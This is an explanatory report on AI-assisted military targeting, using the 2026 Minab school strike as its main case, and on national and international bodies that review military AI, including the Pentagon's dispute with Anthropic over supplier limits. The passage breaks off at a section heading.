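Maven, the American targeting platform, combines image recognition with other data. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to do with twenty people what had required a cell with more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

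American and Israeli forces began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help. By the end of the first month they had struck 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One of the places hit on the first day was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab.

The official findings concern who attacked the school and whether the attack was lawful. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, as AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 182. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.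 The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late November, although an unnamed official told Egypt Independent that Central Command had received the independent findings in April.

The school struck in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed the site as military. For years, satellite images had shown separate walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) takes these details from a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people familiar with the Pentagon inquiry. Almost everything known about the software's part in the strike comes from anonymous sources.

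EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources also said Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to the article, specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. David Petraeus, the retired general named in the headline, was giving an outsider's assessment.

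Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If the account that software proposed the site is also right, staff trusted that proposal but ignored software warnings about the site. A desire to keep to the schedule would explain both failures, while automation bias explains only the first.

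This case resembles the earlier example of the depot that became a clinic, except that the building was a real school. AI's causal role remains unproven. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and planners without AI could have selected the same building from the same database. Maven may have made the error more dangerous by cutting the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes, leaving less time for someone to look at a recent image. To establish that, the Pentagon would have to publish records of who opened which evidence and when, and compare them with how staff checked targets before they had the software.

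### Why an approval can fail

Time pressure is the most familiar cause. In the nine-country experiment, people switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds they had less time and also saw pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and make sure targets are legitimate.

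Errors are also harder to catch when there are many targets. If 99 of every 100 targets on a list are correct, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would still include 130 wrong ones. The officers would have to find them among thousands of correct recommendations, which give them reason to check less carefully. A team of 20 is also less likely than a team of 2,000 to include someone who happens to know that a base has become a school.

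The design of the screen affects what an officer notices. If a record from ten years ago looks the same as one from last week, nothing prompts the officer to question it. A warning helps only if someone has to deal with it before the target can move forward. Design can also reduce overreliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered separate parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same tendency to follow the model when it was wrong.

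Officers may also lack information about a program's confidence score, or misunderstand what it measures. A program might report 95 per cent confidence that a building matches a database entry, but that figure would not show whether the entry was still accurate. In Minab, even a perfect match with the database entry would have identified the school as the target.

When several people share a decision, each may assume that somebody else has checked. The analysts who noticed the playground did not choose the target, and whoever approved the strike may not have known what they had seen. The official who spoke to Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers. A process like this can easily fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because there may be nobody in it who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

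### Can AI make targeting safer?

The first argument for AI is that people have a poor record without it. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, should have relied on what their machine showed. Supporters of military AI expect it to improve accuracy and reduce casualties, and in the experiments correct advice often helped people do better. An officer who rejects a correct warning that a building is a clinic can do as much harm as one who accepts a false report that it is a depot.

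Maven's history since February offers some support for this. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, the software's developer, made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Software might be able to compare every entry in a large database with new satellite images each week, which no team of people could do. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases, and the military has not published figures on how many mistakes the new features have caught.

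Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that only copies existing military tasks can repeat that error faster, and that armed forces seldom ask for features that would prevent it. He is more concerned with whether anyone checks the result afterwards than with whether a person or a machine decides.

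Lewis is right that both sides of this argument need such checks, but they cannot replace control beforehand, because a review after a strike comes too late to protect the people who were hit. The evidence so far shows that AI could protect civilians if commanders used it to question targets. Feldstein says the systems now in use serve mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, which suggests that protecting civilians has not been the priority.

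### When approval amounts to control

An officer needs enough time to check each target properly, and how much is enough depends on the target. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that an object is a missile flying towards a base, but checking a building in a town may require a new image and a call to someone who knows the area. If staff can properly check fifty buildings a day, a commander who wants human control has to limit the day's list to fifty, even if the software can produce more.

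The *information* has to include why the software chose the target, how old the evidence is, and anything that contradicts it. At least some of it must come from a source the software did not use. An officer who checks Maven's recommendation against the database it came from will find that the two agree, even if the database is wrong about the building.

Training should cover the particular system and its failures as well as AI in general. The nine-country study suggests that people who know a little about AI can be more deferential to it, so a short introductory course might increase deference. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of preparing 60 people for a simulated surveillance mission with an AI partner. Participants who read documentation adopted effective strategies fastest but became too cautious to score highly. Those who practised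 with the AI experimented more but reported a weaker understanding of how it worked. The researchers recommend combining documentation with practice.

The last condition is real *freedom to refuse*. The identification experiments cannot test it, because their participants could reject the advice without penalty, whereas an officer may face a commander who expects a certain number of strikes by morning. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure is not showing automation bias, because the organisation has already made the choice. The reported "sweeping approval" for officers to adopt Lavender's lists would be an example.

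An officer is free to refuse only if they can reject or delay a target without a superior's permission and without damage to their career. A low rate of refusals does not prove that officers lack this freedom, because the software may be accurate. An armed force could find out whether approval is a formality by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the lists its officers review during exercises, and checking whether the officers reject them.

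## Who reviews military AI inside governments and alliances today?

Defence ministries review most military AI themselves before it enters service. Their reviewers can delay a weapon, set conditions on its use or reject it. They rarely examine individual attacks, and software that only recommends targets often does not go through the strictest checks. Legislatures can demand reports and change the law. In 2026, one American supplier also tried to impose its own limits.

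### The weapons review

The oldest of these checks is the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty also applies to weapons bought abroad. An importer can't rely solely on the exporter's review, because the two countries may have joined different treaties.

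Each state decides who conducts the review, usually lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed forces. They first establish what the weapon does and how the force intends to use it. Then they ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a user can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They can approve the weapon, reject it or restrict its use, for example to the open sea, but their review cannot prevent an unlawful attack with a lawful weapon. Restrictions probably matter more than rejections, since few weapons are unlawful everywhere.

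More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only around twenty have publicly described a regular review procedure. Others may have one they have not disclosed, because the protocol does not require them to publish anything. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s, although it is not a party to the protocol.

Software is hard to review under this procedure because it changes after the lawyers have finished. Suppose they approve the loitering munition that searches for missile launchers, and a month later the manufacturer retrains its image recognition on a new type of launcher. The update might make the munition more accurate in desert but less accurate on farmland, where it now mistakes crane lorries for launchers. Fully reviewing every update would delay urgent corrections for months, but without any further review, the old approval would cover a weapon that behaves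 differently. A weapon that keeps learning during use is even harder to review because testers have no fixed version to examine. Governments have not agreed on which changes should require a new review.

The first question about decision-support software is whether it counts as a "means or method of warfare." A government could reasonably decide that a program for ranking targets does, but it could also buy the program as ordinary office software, in which case no weapons lawyer would see it.

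Procurement is a good time to insist on safeguards. In March 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented a report on military procurement at a side event listed by UNODA. The event note describes procurement as the phase in which officials specify how people and machines will interact, carry out legal reviews and test whether a system is trustworthy. A buyer could, for instance, require the screen to show how old each record is. But the report also covers how states are speeding up procurement to get military AI sooner, and a faster purchase leaves less time for such demands.

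### Senior approval in the United States

The United States adds a political and military review to the legal one. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve certain weapons twice, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

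1. **Before formal development.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design allows for human judgement, that attacks will stay within the time and area the commander intends, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Plans for testing must exist, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.
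2. **Before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The reviewers now want evidence rather than plans, including tests under realistic conditions, training for operators, and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. The full legal review must also be complete.

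A working group prepares the officials for these decisions. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing, AI and acquisition offices and from the Joint Staff, and all must be government employees or serving officers. Requests go to the office for emerging capabilities policy. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, was its director in 2023. He had told Breaking Defense that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

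The Pentagon's directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected; supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking objects rather than people; and systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not apply at all to cyber operations, mines or systems that are not weapons.

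An air-defence battery is therefore exempt even in automatic mode if it is defending a staffed base against a sudden or massed attack and an operator can stop it. The loitering munition would need both approvals because its commander chose a type of launcher, and under the directive a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group". The software that lists the warehouse would not need the senior review because an officer still selects the target. This is true whether the Pentagon classes the software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon or as something other than a weapon.

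The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review based on how it intends to use them, whereas the Geneva characterization is based on what a system can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack. Such a drone can stay exempt as long as the military uses it only in that way. Commanders need senior approval to change that use, but the change might require only new software and standing orders.

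Just Security also finds a gap in the phrase "specific target group". Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that an aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for each tank separately, which would leave software to judge which tanks had belonged to the formation.

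Under the directive, a weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved, but the directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon submits it for review. Unless someone asks, the working group does not advise on whether a review is necessary. Smaller changes still require testing to make sure they have not damaged safety features.

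The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A separate legal review is still required, but the directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has carried out its own drone strikes.

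The Pentagon has not disclosed the results of its autonomous weapon reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore can't tell whether reviewers have ever refused a weapon, or how often. A low number of refusals would not necessarily mean the reviews are lenient, since the services may drop doubtful projects before submitting them.

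### Has the directive changed?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of it. The directive's 2023 version was still in force when Trump signed the memorandum, but public sources do not establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what it changed. Part of the new policy may stay secret because the memorandum called for a classified annex.

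One part of the memorandum took effect immediately, rescinding President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons.

The order does not make clear what a new directive would contain. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggested that it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The White House complained of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents and wants faster adoption of AI. But it also wants rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable. An update could loosen the senior review, or it could just clarify the definitions, as Just Security recommended.

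### The people who do the checking

The wording of the directive matters less if the offices behind it lack staff. Three of them have struggled or shrunk since 2024.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses for the Pentagon whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the directive relies on that office for testing standards and checks after software changes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, as reported in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

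Some programmes left the list for innocent reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. More worryingly, by February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route for buying weapons, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to watch that route more closely. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The reorganisation also eliminated a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

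Hegseth has defended faster buying by saying that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument is serious because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that testers have delayed. But a recognition system that fails in farmland also increases operational risk, and the danger falls partly on civilians who had no say in the decision. The GAO found a risk of undetected faults but did not confirm that any had reached troops.

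The Responsible AI Division has a wider remit, which includes non-weapon software. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports further GAO findings that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The staff shortage also affects reviews under Directive 3000.09, because reviewers must check each AI weapon against the same plan.

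The third group worked to reduce civilian harm. In 2022, after years of criticism of American air strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan to place specialists in its commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The specialists were to tell planners where civilians lived and worked, and to learn from strikes that went wrong. They could advise a commander but not veto an attack. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon meant to close the centre and the policy office that worked with it, although Congress had written the centre into law.

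This may be the most important of the three losses for targeting software, because specialists in civilian harm check who is inside a building, while testers check whether the system works as designed. According to Bloomberg's sources, no such specialist had assessed the school in Minab, though nobody can know whether the planners would have listened to one.

### Britain, France and NATO

Britain's rules cover more kinds of AI than Directive 3000.09, but they don't give senior officials a veto, as the directive does. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which sets requirements for AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, including AI used for office work. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officer makes sure the organisation has procedures for training,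 managing risk and escalating serious problems, and submits a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can examine.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the senior officers' role is "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and staff manage most risks locally. The senior officers do not test or certify individual systems or decide whether to deploy them. So a senior officer is responsible for making sure that somebody would find and report a dangerous flaw in a targeting program, but not for looking for it personally.

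The same report describes the policy as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but many had not. The report also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That may be true, but the conclusion rests on the organisations' statements about themselves, and the public has only the ministry's summary of them.

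Britain also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, including critics. It helped write the ministry's ethical principles and has reviewed draft policies and real cases. It met ten times between its creation in 2021 and October 2025, or two to three times a year. That is often enough to improve a policy, but not to examine a steady flow of weapons, let alone targets.

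France's Defence Ethics Committee, created in 2020, has 18 civilian and military members and advises the minister for the armed forces. In a 2021 opinion, the committee said France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but would allow partially autonomous ones under conditions that keep the military command in control. The committee can claim some influence on weapons policy, because the opinion gave ministers a reasoned position to defend in Geneva and gave the public a standard to hold them to. But it does not approve weapons, and the minister can ignore its advice.

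NATO allies set up the Data and AI Review Board in 2022 as a forum for exchanging good practice and applying the alliance's principles, and its members represent them. Its first task was to draw up a certification standard that companies and armed forces could use to check their AI projects. A good standard could influence what thirty-two countries buy, but despite its name, the board has no power to inspect an ally's targeting system or withdraw it from use.

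| Body | Members | Power | Publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs at each stage | Can block a covered weapon, unless waived | No comment on particular weapons | Inside the Pentagon |
| British senior officers | Leaders of 17 defence organisations | Run internal procedures; do not certify systems | Ministry's summary | Inside the ministry |
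| British ethics panel | Defence staff and outside experts | Advice on policy | Ministry describes its work | Partial |
| French ethics committee | 18 civilians and officers | Advice to the minister | Has published major opinions | Partial |
| NATO board | Representatives of allies | Standards and exchange of practice | General information | Depends on allied governments |

The body in this table with the strongest power is also among the least independent and most secretive. The panels with outside members can only advise, so outsiders cannot stop anything. Governments may withhold that power because they fear outsiders would leak secrets or delay urgent weapons.

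### What can legislatures do?

Parliaments are independent of the armed forces and control their funding, so they could in principle stop a weapon altogether, but they depend on defence ministries for information. The US Congress has passed laws to get more of it. Its defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members of those committees may therefore know much more than the public.

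In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. It proposed to turn the senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive. As described by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would:

- require supervision by operators and a way to intervene in or end an attack;
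- require records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records and the repository would do the most to fill the gaps in the present system, because they would give investigators material to examine after an attack. But the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also rely on the operational-testing office to check the weapons, though the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

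The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon, asking it to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress. But Republicans on the Senate committee had accepted it, and it followed a text from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, so members of both parties share concern about the subject.

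Congress can also investigate, but only with the Pentagon's cooperation or enough votes to compel it. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers told defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that faulty operations may have resulted. A letter from the minority party does not oblige anyone to answer. Even a formal request can fail, as when Congress directed the operational-testing office to report within 60 days on the effects of its own reorganisation. The office had missed that deadline by May 2026, according to Defense News.

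In Britain, a House of Lords committee spent much of 2023 examining AI in weapon systems. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to widen the ethics panel's remit and publish its membership and minutes. The government had to respond publicly but did not have to comply. Such an inquiry is good at exposing weak procedures and can hear from critics whom a ministry might not invite, but it takes place years too early or too late to oversee any particular strike.

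### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

A company that sells AI to an armed force can restrict its use by contract. The company rules out certain uses in advance, whereas a review examines individual weapons or attacks. In 2026, such restrictions led to a bitter dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude works with Maven.

On 9 January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. Liang calls the measures against the company unprecedented.

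The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. No company may have the ability to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals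 court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings applied different laws to different designations, so they conflict less than they seem to. Both concern what the government may do to a supplier that says no, and neither settles who should decide how an armed force uses AI.

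The government's case rests on democracy and reliability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for the armed forces, but they don't elect the managers of an AI company. Commanders also need to know that a system will work during an operation. If a supplier could switch the system off, or change how it behaves out of disapproval of a mission, soldiers might die. Planning would be harder still if several suppliers with different principles had this power.

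Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human supervision, and a developer is well placed to judge the reliability of its own product. A company is also usually free to decline to sell a service for a purpose it considers dangerous. Declining in advance is different from sabotaging a system that soldiers are using, and a contract could permit refusal in advance while prohibiting sabotage.

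"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The United States denies that humanitarian law separately requires human control, and its directive allows autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved. The executive branch would therefore largely decide for itself which uses are unlawful. This is a good reason for Congress to write firmer rules. It doesn't justify leaving the matter to companies permanently, because the Pentagon can replace a supplier that refuses with one that agrees, and a company can drop its principles when it needs the money.

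Supplier limits also leave out much of what armed forces now do with AI. Anthropic's exception concerned fully autonomous weapons, so it would not have prevented an officer from using Maven to help select the school in Minab, because a person approved that strike.

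## What outside oversight bodies have been proposed?

Researchers and UN officials have proposed several kinds of outside oversight for AI, from expert networks to teams of inspectors. Most of these bodies would examine AI systems before use or collect reports after something goes wrong. None of the proposals below would let outsiders check a particular target before an attack. Some concern civilian AI and apply to targeting only by analogy.

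Six features determine what an oversight body can do: who its members are, what triggers a review, when the review happens, what information the members see, which criteria they apply, and what effect a finding has. A review can happen before an armed force fields a system, before an attack, or after one. Most proposals specify a few of these features and leave the rest to later negotiations.

### An expert network for military AI

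*Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), contains the most detailed of the proposals for military AI. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission at the first REAIM summit. Its 18 members include Michael Horowitz, who once directed the Pentagon office that receives requests under Directive 3000.09, and Jeroen van den Hoven, one of the two philosophers who proposed the tracking and tracing conditions. Both served on the drafting committee.

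The commission recommends an international network of experts in military operations, AI, law and ethics. The network would mostly give advice, but two of its tasks come closer to oversight. It would keep a repository of incidents involving military AI and introduce a cycle in which armed forces assess their own readiness and peers review the results. The commission also proposes a database of military AI capabilities. An entry on a weapon system would describe its code, how the armed force bought and tested it, and how troops use it.

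The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not cover military matters. The commission would like a similar panel for military AI to give governments credible information and help them build expertise.

Armed forces would keep most of the evidence themselves. GC REAIM asks them to log when people intervened, which software patches they installed and what the system produced. It also asks them to investigate unexpected outputs and give operators a secure way to report misuse within the chain of command. An outside investigator would need these records, but the commission gives its network no right to demand them and no power to suspend a system.

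An armed force therefore has a strong incentive to leave its worst mistakes out of the repository. The commission responds that armed forces already report accidents with other equipment, and that its recommendations start with basic steps and could lead to formal mechanisms as states agree on more. This response is reasonable for a drone that goes off course on a training range, but weaker for a strike that kills civilians, as the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into Minab suggests.

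GC REAIM found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. Even if failures were reported honestly, a repository of them could not settle that question, because calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many attacks went as planned.

### An agreement on incidents

GC REAIM also wants states to negotiate a legally binding AI Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972, after a series of accidents between their forces in the 1960s. It set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met. The commission attributes the 1972 agreement's success to its narrow aim, since it addressed one way an accident could grow into a war neither side wanted.

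An AI version would require "degrees of transparency on AI during peacetime". The commission does not specify what governments would disclose or what would count as an incident. Governments might, for example, agree to warn each other before testing autonomous aircraft near a shared border, and to explain quickly when a system behaved in a way its operators did not intend. The governments would monitor each other, so this design needs no independent members.

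The closest existing arrangement is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. It lets each government ask the other what happened, but a channel alone doesn't oblige either one to answer truthfully or open its records.

Software is much harder to observe than ships. Both navies can see on radar which vessel turned towards the other, but only one side knows what a targeting program recommended and whether an officer followed it. A government could therefore order a deliberate attack and blame a malfunction. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned the Security Council in November 2026 against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

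GC REAIM replies that the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the risk of unintended clashes between two enemy governments, so an agreement can help even when trust is low. That is a good argument for an agreement meant to prevent war, but such an agreement doesn't help the families of people killed by mistake, who would want to know whether the excuse was true.

### Teams of inspectors

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes giving outsiders far more access. According to the paper, current commitments on AI rely on each party verifying itself, and several parties should instead verify military systems together. They could inspect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), code, training data and logs for dangerous capabilities connected with autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The paper also recommends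 tamper-resistant safeguards and a system for monitoring how much computing power the participating countries use to develop military AI. It compares this to nuclear monitoring.

Most of that work would happen before an armed force used a system, although investigators could also use the logs after an attack. The inspectors would need precise definitions of what they were looking for. The paper acknowledges that perfect definitions may never exist and that human oversight remains critical until states accept formal ones.

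A rival who can read the weights of an image-recognition model may be able to work out how to fool it. If an army shared the model used in its loitering munition, the enemy might soon paint its launchers in a pattern the munition could not recognise. The paper replies that oversight of military AI cannot work without rigorous verification by several parties, and that discussing definitions now would discourage states from rushing to build weapons that resist verification. These arguments support inspections but do not reduce the risk of showing a rival the weights.

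*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers sending inspectors into military factories to check that nobody is building particularly powerful weapons, such as new weapons of mass destruction. These inspectors would probably not examine a program that ranks targets. The paper rates the inspections as highly feasible within two to four years, but lists a lack of political will and the loss of privacy as large barriers. It also says inspectors probably could not search reliably for weapons that nobody has invented yet. Its only answer to the privacy problem is that inspections should ideally reveal as little as possible.

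The best-known model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff visit nuclear sites and interview the people who work there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar International AI Agency, which would develop safeguard standards and monitor and inspect the data centres behind the most advanced AI models. Inspections would be introduced gradually, starting with trials. The paper points out that the arms agreements of the early 1970s also began without on-site inspectors, relying on satellites, seismographs and intelligence.

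Companies would worry about their trade secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for that reason. The paper suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. It also acknowledges that democratic countries should not have to follow safeguards that others ignore, and therefore proposes bringing all the main AI states into the same forum.

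This agency would apply to military targeting only by a weak analogy. A data centre that trains an advanced model is large and hard to hide, but the software in a loitering munition can run on a small computer inside the weapon. Inspecting chips also would not have revealed the outdated database entry for the school in Minab. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was more cautious about creating such an agency. In a passage that GC REAIM quotes, it wrote that states might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated".

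cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a policy paper addressed to the European Union, gives a strategic reason for inspections. It argues that Western rules on meaningful human control are defensible only alongside international commitments that each side can verify. Otherwise the countries that follow the rules would bear the costs, without enough benefit to civilians or to deterrence to justify them. An inspectorate could reassure a careful army that its enemy was under the same limits.

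### Voluntary standards

GC REAIM also suggests a voluntary alternative to a treaty, a "soft law" framework with a mechanism to implement it. The framework would draw attention to existing duties under humanitarian law and newer norms for military AI, and turn shared principles into measurable practices. Its model is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which has a method for assessing countries' readiness.

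*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), by Ryan Badman of Harvard and others, argues that autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions bring new risks, including unexpected escalation, unreliability in unfamiliar surroundings and the erosion of human oversight. A useful framework would have to measure how well armed forces control these risks.

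Governments can revise a voluntary framework more easily than a treaty when the technology changes. But a voluntary framework can't constrain governments that don't join, and those least willing to accept limits have the most reason not to. The commission points out that UNESCO's recommendation won broad international support although it is not binding. However, supporting general ethical principles is easier for a government than letting others measure how its army uses AI.

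### The Secretary-General's call

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year. He said it should be "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the end of the summit, he asked governments only to begin discussions.

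The AI safety framework that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced AI models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. He did not say who would sit on the oversight body or what it could do to a company or government that failed its tests.

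The call does not explicitly cover military use. At the Security Council the next day, Guterres repeated it and then discussed AI targeting as a separate danger. He asked for a different remedy for autonomous weapons, a legally binding instrument. He also wanted governments to build their cooperation on the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which exclude military matters. A government could fairly cite all of this to keep its targeting software out of the framework.

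The framework might still affect military AI indirectly, because an independent evaluation of a general-purpose model such as Claude could expose weaknesses that matter in both civilian and military work. However, the evaluators would not see the armed force's data or the screen its officers use, or know how long those officers have to decide.

In its report on the speech, the news agency AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. Guterres proposes starting with a small set of shared measures rather than a complete system. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for them.

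### Boards that could halt a system

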